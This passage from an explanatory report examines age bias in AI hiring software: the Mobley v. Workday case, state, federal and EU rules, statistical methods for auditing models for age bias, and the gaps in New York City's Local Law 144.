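Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as age. That does not rule out bias through proxies such as graduation year.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to decertify the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If the court agrees, the members will have to pursue their claims individually. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the members at all. In a second filing, Workday opposes broader class claims, which also concern race, sex and disability. The court will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

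Workday also says that the people suing it reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, their rejections alone are poor evidence that AI caused them. But the comparison doesn't rule out harm from the feature, because it could lower older applicants' success rate from 10% to 5% and most of them would report rejection or silence with or without it.

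The biggest weakness in the age claim may be a lack of data. A disparate-impact claim requires evidence of both a disparity and its cause. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help identify older applicants, and those years might also allow a rough analysis of the outcomes.

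### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on AI and hiring. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

An executive order cannot repeal the Act or overrule the Supreme Court, so private disparate-impact cases can continue. The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination, such as the fixed age limits alleged against iTutorGroup. But intent is harder to prove when a model has learned the bias, so applicants now have to pursue most such cases without the agency's help.

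### State laws

Some states have passed their own laws on AI in hiring:

- **Illinois:** An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, with a start date of 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment or hiring. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. This may help older applicants in Illinois, where the Seventh Circuit has ruled out federal disparate-impact claims.
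- **Colorado:** A 2024 law requires employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. In March 2026, HR Dive expected it to take effect at the end of June. The state had already postponed it once, so that forecast does not establish that it is in force.
- **Connecticut:** Since 1 October 2026, employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Applicants still have to prove the discrimination.

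New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools.

### The European Union

EU law forbids both direct age discrimination in recruitment and indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. It expressly covers applicants and does not limit protection to people aged 40 and over. An employer can justify a practice that disadvantages an age group if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

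The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for the companies that make and use AI systems. Under the Act, systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk. Their makers must check training data for possible biases, manage risks, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers that use such a system must tell applicants.

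These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so employers may not have to comply by the original date. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. The ban should keep software that misreads emotions in older faces out of many European job interviews.

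### Why individual complaints may not be enough

A rejected applicant rarely knows whether software assessed the application. The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup could expose the alleged rule because it had no exceptions. A learned bias would usually be less obvious. If a model selected 20% of younger applicants and 16% of equally qualified older ones, a tester would need to send roughly 1,400 applications for each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

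Lawsuits can force companies to hand over data, but they are slow and may still not produce the necessary evidence. Mobley's case is nearly four years old, and its expert has apparently not analysed age. In June 2026, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. So the company does not have to give the applicants what may be the most direct evidence of how its software treats different groups.

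Companies also have an incentive not to test their software. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing recommends monitoring hiring outcomes but acknowledges in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that employers who look for problems may find them. A legal duty to test would weaken this incentive, particularly if regulators could see the results. It would also protect people who never suspect discrimination or cannot afford to sue.

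Testing hiring software for age bias requires information about applicants' ages, which some would prefer not to give, and small employers may be unable to test a complicated product themselves. Vendors are better placed to test it because they can combine data from many customers, though each employer's settings could still change the results. A duty to test also does not compensate applicants the software has already rejected, so they would still need the right to sue.

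## Which audits can detect age bias, and what do they miss?

No single audit detects every form of age bias. Counting the ages in a dataset shows who is represented, but not how a model will treat people of different ages. Comparing selection rates across age groups can reveal a gap among real applicants without explaining its cause. New York City requires employers to audit some hiring software, but only for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, not age.

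### Counting ages in a dataset

An auditor can count ages by sorting the people in a dataset into brackets and comparing each bracket's share of the dataset with its share of the expected users. If people over 65 make up 5% of the recordings and 20% of the expected users, the ratio is 0.25. The auditor needs reliable ages and brackets that extend well past 65, which many face and speech datasets lack.

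Auditors can check text by counting words instead of people. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) searched for terms for old age in C4, a large collection of web text. The terms appeared 110,000 times, and the words most associated with them included "dementia" and "degeneration". The terms were also linked to topics such as assisted living and skin care. The search found that older people were both underrepresented and narrowly portrayed. But such a search misses older people whom the text doesn't describe as old, such as a 70-year-old judge called only "the judge".

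Deleting pages that portray older people badly is one of the easiest remedies, but according to the paper, it could make older people even scarcer in the data. Counting also does not detect prejudiced labels.

### Comparing error rates by age

An auditor can run the system on people whose ages and correct answers are known, then calculate the error rate for each age group. This can reveal failures that an overall average hides. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) had four models estimate people's ages from images and counted a guess as correct if it was within five years. Three open models (Phi, Qwen and Gemma) guessed correctly for 33% to 51% of people overall, but for only 8% to 32% of people aged 70 and over. The accuracy of Google's Gemini was more even, ranging from 40% to 66% across the age groups.

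A test with few older people can easily miss a real gap. The number of people an auditor needs in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An auditor needs about 1,030 people in each group to tell an error rate of 14% from one of 10%, and about 3,800 to tell 12% from 10%.

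These cases also have to be independent. A thousand words from ten speakers are not, because one hoarse speaker can account for many of the errors.

Error rates also depend on which answers the auditor treats as correct. If the auditor checks a hiring model against a prejudiced employer's past decisions, a model that copied every decision would have an error rate of zero for every age group. Comparing error rates therefore works better for speech recognition, where a careful listener can establish the right answer, than for hiring.

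### Measuring associations between words

The Word Embedding Association Test can check whether a model associates older people with unpleasant things. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it from the Implicit Association Test for people. The auditor chooses two sets of target words, such as young people's names (X) and old people's names (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant ones (B). Each name w gets a score:

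s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means the name is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose two young names score 0.10 and 0.06, and two old names score −0.02 and −0.06. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.063. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. If every score were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9. A large effect size means the model separates the two sets of names clearly, but the associations may still be weak.

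To check whether the result could be due to chance, the auditor divides the same names into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four names can be divided in only six ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 ways.

The result also depends on which words the auditor picks. *WordBias* (2021), a tool for exploring these associations, includes Arthur in its list of young names and Amy in its list of old ones. Yet when Gemini wrote stories about older adults, it named almost every main character Arthur. A test that used this list could understate a bias against older people, and a different list might reveal a stereotype that this one misses. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), the test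 can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but cannot rule one out.

The test requires access to the numbers inside a model, which companies often keep private. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) instead turned the human association test into prompts for GPT-4. Age produced the strongest bias of any trait in the study, with scores above 0.75 in every language (0 means no bias). GPT-4 is several generations old, and a strong association does not show that a model would treat an older applicant worse.

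Auditors can also look for associations in what a model writes. *Who Gets Which Message?* had models write messages for four age groups, then compared how often each type of word appeared in messages to one group and in messages to the other three combined. Suppose words about tradition make up 30 of the 300 words counted in messages to people over 65, and 30 of the 900 counted in messages to everyone else. The odds ratio is (30 ÷ 270) ÷ (30 ÷ 870), or about 3.2. The study adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly changes the result here. Combining the other groups can hide a gradual trend, because if messages to people aged 45 to 64 also mention tradition often, the ratio for people over 65 will be lower.

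### Question sets with age items

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for QA, is a widely used set of about 58,000 questions on several kinds of social bias, including age. In one age item, an old man and a younger man try to remember details of a gala, and the question is who has trouble remembering. In the ambiguous version, nothing in the text answers the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the other version, the text makes clear who has trouble, so the auditor can check whether the model follows a stereotype despite that evidence.

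*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score for the ambiguous questions as:

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means the wrong answers fit the stereotype as often as they go against it, and a positive score means they fit it more often. For questions with a clear answer, the formula leaves out the accuracy term. The table shows two invented models, each answering 200 ambiguous questions about age.

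| | Correct ("unknown") | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 100 | 55 | 45 | 5 |

Both models have a bias score of 5, but Model B gives nearly four times as many stereotypical answers. An auditor should therefore report accuracy alongside the score.

*HALF* (2025) tested eight models on the ambiguous questions, and the best-scoring model, Claude 4, did worst on age. On the paper's scale, where 0 is best and more negative scores are worse, Claude 4 averaged −3.3 across all categories, compared with −9.5 for GPT-4.1. Claude 4 scored 0.0 for gender identity, race and sexual orientation, but −9.4 for age. The paper attributes the good scores for gender and race to recent work by developers, which fits the suggestion that developers have paid less attention to age.

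A model can do well on BBQ by recognising words such as "old". *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaces these labels with clues, such as "Person A has wrinkles" and "Person B has smooth skin". It uses only clues that people in a separate survey consistently linked to the same group. Questions that a clue could help answer directly were removed, such as who walks faster when the clue is about walking.

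When the models reasoned step by step about ambiguous age questions, Claude 4.5's accuracy fell from 95% with explicit labels to 39% with clues, and Gemini 3's fell from 99% to 45%. Part of the fall may come from the format, because a model that reads about someone's wrinkles just before a question may treat that detail as a hint. The tests also included versions with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, but a pen suggests no answer to a question about memory, so that comparison does not fully rule out this explanation.

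CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the auditor checks which sentence the model rates as more likely. An age pair might be "My grandfather can't use a computer" and "My grandson can't use a computer". If the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability in far more than half of the pairs, it has probably learned the stereotypes. However, it may rate some sentences higher just because their words are more common. According to *Investigating Subtler Biases in LLMs* (2023), CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, including age, in masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Chatbots work differently, and their developers often do not release the probabilities that the test needs.

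Multiple-choice scores also do not measure what a model writes around its answer. Dewan and colleagues found ageist stereotypes even in responses that were not explicitly biased. A model could correctly answer that nobody can tell who works in tech, then add that older people often find technology difficult. Companies can also train their models on published questions, which may improve the scores more than it changes the models' behaviour elsewhere.

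### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test runs a system twice on inputs that differ only in age. It applies the logic of a correspondence study to software. The auditor needs realistic cases and access to the system, but no data on real applicants. A consistent difference between the two results shows that the age cue affected them.

Paired résumé tests need fewer cases than a comparison of separate groups, because the auditor compares each résumé with a version of itself that shows a different age. Suppose only the younger version gets an interview in 5% of pairs, and only the older version does in 1%. The gap is 4 percentage points, the same as between rates of 14% and 10% in separate groups, but about 290 pairs are enough to detect it with the same reliability.

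Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models write résumés with no clues to identity, then make copies that each add a clue to one trait, such as age or disability, without changing the qualifications. A program ranks all the résumés against a job description, and the researchers calculate nine measures of the differences. Because some of the invented candidates suit the job and others do not, the test can detect whether a clue unfairly lowers a qualified candidate's rank or raises an unqualified candidate's.

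Auditors use several measures because a small change in score can have a large effect. If presenting a candidate as older lowers their score from 0.81 to 0.80, they might drop from 9th to 12th and miss a shortlist of ten. A drop from 40th to 43rd would make no practical difference.

In a demonstration with 100 candidates and five jobs, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits for every trait. Measures of rank movement and ranking quality gave some borderline warnings, and the researchers conclude that auditors should use several measures. One warning was for the neutral résumés, which had no added trait. This suggests that some borderline results reflect general weaknesses in the ranking program rather than bias. Six of the seven researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, and the study demonstrates a method rather than independently auditing a commercial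 product.

A model that picks applicants at random is useless, but it can pass a counterfactual test because it treats every age alike. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested competence and fairness together in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. In some pairs of résumés, one had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more, so it was the right choice. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 96% of these pairs. In other pairs, the qualifications were equal, so a good model should decline to choose if the instructions allow it.

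Castleman and colleagues varied race and gender. Their method would be harder to apply to age because it requires auditors to classify every detail on a résumé as relevant or irrelevant. A first job in 1985 can be both, because it suggests the applicant's age, which is irrelevant, and may also show 40 years of experience, which is relevant.

Counterfactual tests also cannot count the older people whom an advertisement discouraged from applying, and they may not match the settings a particular employer uses.

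### Comparing the selection rates of real applicants

Auditors can calculate the selection-rate ratio from an employer's own records. They divide the share of one group that the employer selected by the share it selected from the group with the highest selection rate. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The text quoted in that paper covers race, sex and ethnic groups and does not mention age, so auditors who use the rule for age are applying it beyond the groups listed there.

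The choice of age brackets can decide whether a system passes, as in this invented example.

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to under-40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 500 | 82 | 16.4% | 0.82 |
| 40–54 | 350 | 70 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 55 and over | 150 | 12 | 8% | 0.40 |

An auditor who puts everyone aged 40 and over in one group gets a ratio of 0.82, which passes. The difference between the selection rates, 20% and 16.4%, is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Yet the employer selects people aged 55 and over at less than half the rate of people under 40, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. An auditor should use narrower age brackets and choose them before looking at the results.

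This audit includes the effects of proxies and of the employer's own settings, which other audits may miss. But it does not show what causes a gap in rates between age groups. For example, older applicants might apply for more senior jobs with more competition. Equal rates also do not prove fairness, since older applicants' extra experience could offset a penalty for age.

### Why age is especially hard to audit

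Many employers do not ask for a date of birth, partly to avoid discrimination claims, so auditors often lack the data they need. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of missing data. If a group has a known applicants, s of whom the employer selected, and another x applicants did not give their details, the group's true selection rate is between:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

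Suppose another 100 applicants in the example above gave no age. The selection rate for people aged 55 and over could then be anywhere from 4.8% to 44.8%, a range too wide to be useful. If the auditor knows that the employer selected 10 of those 100 people, the range narrows to between 5% and 13.75%. The rate for people under 40 is 20%, so the ratio is at most 0.69 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule whatever the ages of those 100 people. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the outcomes of people who did not give their details.

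Experience normally rises with age, and a model may reward experience while penalising age. An auditor can separate the two effects by testing the older applicant's version of a résumé with and without the extra experience, and reporting both results.

An audit that changes only the date of birth will miss age bias if the model ignores that field and reacts to proxies such as graduation years. The auditor has to change the dates, the first name and any outdated software together to measure their combined effect, then change them one at a time to find which ones the model reacts to.

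An audit can miss age bias if the effects on men and women cancel out. If a model adds 4 points to older men's scores and subtracts 4 from older women's, its average age effect is zero when there are equal numbers of each. Testing men and women separately avoids this but needs more data. To detect the gap between 14% and 10% for both sexes, an auditor would need about 1,030 people in each of four groups: older men, younger men, older women and younger women.

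A language model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to age. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* asked small models to choose between pairs of names, some popular in the 1980s and others in the 2010s. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. In every model, the order of the names mattered more than their age. An auditor who always listed the older name second would mistake the effect of order for ageism. The study also provides little evidence about older people, since most people with names from the 1980s are now in their late thirties or forties.

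Companies often store a model in a more compact form to save money, which can change its results. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect on about 180 BBQ questions about age. Accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for one model and 7.2 for another, but did not clearly change for a third. These results are exploratory and come from 33 comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They still suggest that auditors should test the exact version people use and repeat the audit when it changes.

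### Did the training data cause the bias?

An audit of a model's outputs cannot show where a bias came from. A preference for younger applicants could come from the training text, from people's ratings during tuning, from the employer's instructions or from the way the model chooses its words. Finding too few older people in the training data does not prove that this caused the bias, since the data may have other faults.

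The clearest evidence that models learn bias from their training text comes from simple models. Caliskan and colleagues found that a purely statistical model trained on ordinary web text reproduced a range of biases that people show on the Implicit Association Test. Nobody had tuned the model or told it what to prefer, so the text is the most likely source of the biases.

For other models, researchers can change the training data and train the model again. Suppose a hiring model gives older applicants lower scores. The researchers could train four versions that are otherwise identical:

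- **Original:** uses the employer's records unchanged.
- **More older people:** adds older applicants from the same employer, with the same hiring rate.
- **Corrected labels:** replaces "hired" with independent judgements of who was qualified.
- **Random change:** alters the same number of records, chosen without regard to age.

If only the corrected labels remove the gap, the cause was probably the employer's past decisions rather than a shortage of older people. The random change shows how much the gap moves when the data changes in a way that should not matter. The researchers should also train each version several times, because two runs on the same data can, by chance, produce different models.

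Even this experiment may not show where a bias came from. If researchers remove it by adding thousands of flattering stories about older workers, the stories may have offset a bias that came from somewhere else. Removing the suspected cause would give stronger evidence.

Retraining is affordable for small models. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) traced word associations, such as men with science and women with the arts, to their sources in text from Simple English Wikipedia and 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The same approach could work for age. Retraining a leading language model from scratch would cost too much for most researchers, but they can compare copies of an open model saved at different stages of training, as Bone and colleagues did with Olmo 3, or train an existing model further on altered data. These methods can show what a later stage of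 training changed, but not what the model had already learned from its original text.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

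The audits must report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not have to cover age, because the law takes its categories from a federal form on which employers report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity. Employers can test for age bias voluntarily, but nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined covered only the required categories. The researchers cite research suggesting that industry lobbying contributed to the law's lack of attention to age, disability and pregnancy.

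The law also leaves out many uses of AI. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It does not cover software that searches for candidates or invites people to apply, so an audit would not detect a system that showed vacancies mainly to younger people. It does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

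If a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Most employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants, so this comparison can miss a disadvantage at the higher scores needed to get an interview. Suppose half of the older applicants score just above the median but none reaches the top tenth. A similar test for age would find no problem, yet an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would reject every older applicant.

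Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, from July 2023 to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, some applicants' sex or race was missing. If all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others.

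Some of the audits used invented test data instead of real hiring records. The law allows this when an employer has too few records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on an audit that combines data from many companies, though it may reveal little about how any one of them uses the tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least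 17 possible problems in the same audits.

The department received very few complaints, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But its complaint line misdirected most test calls, so the low number is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended, but enforcing the current rules more strictly would still not require anyone to test for age bias.

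If the city added age to the list of categories, some of the existing rules would still weaken an age audit. Auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 1,500 applicants, they could omit the ratio for people over 65 if there were fewer than 30 of them. The city also forbids auditors to infer missing personal details, which might prevent them from estimating ages from graduation years. Even without these rules, a single selection could noticeably change the ratio for a small group. In an example the city published, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.
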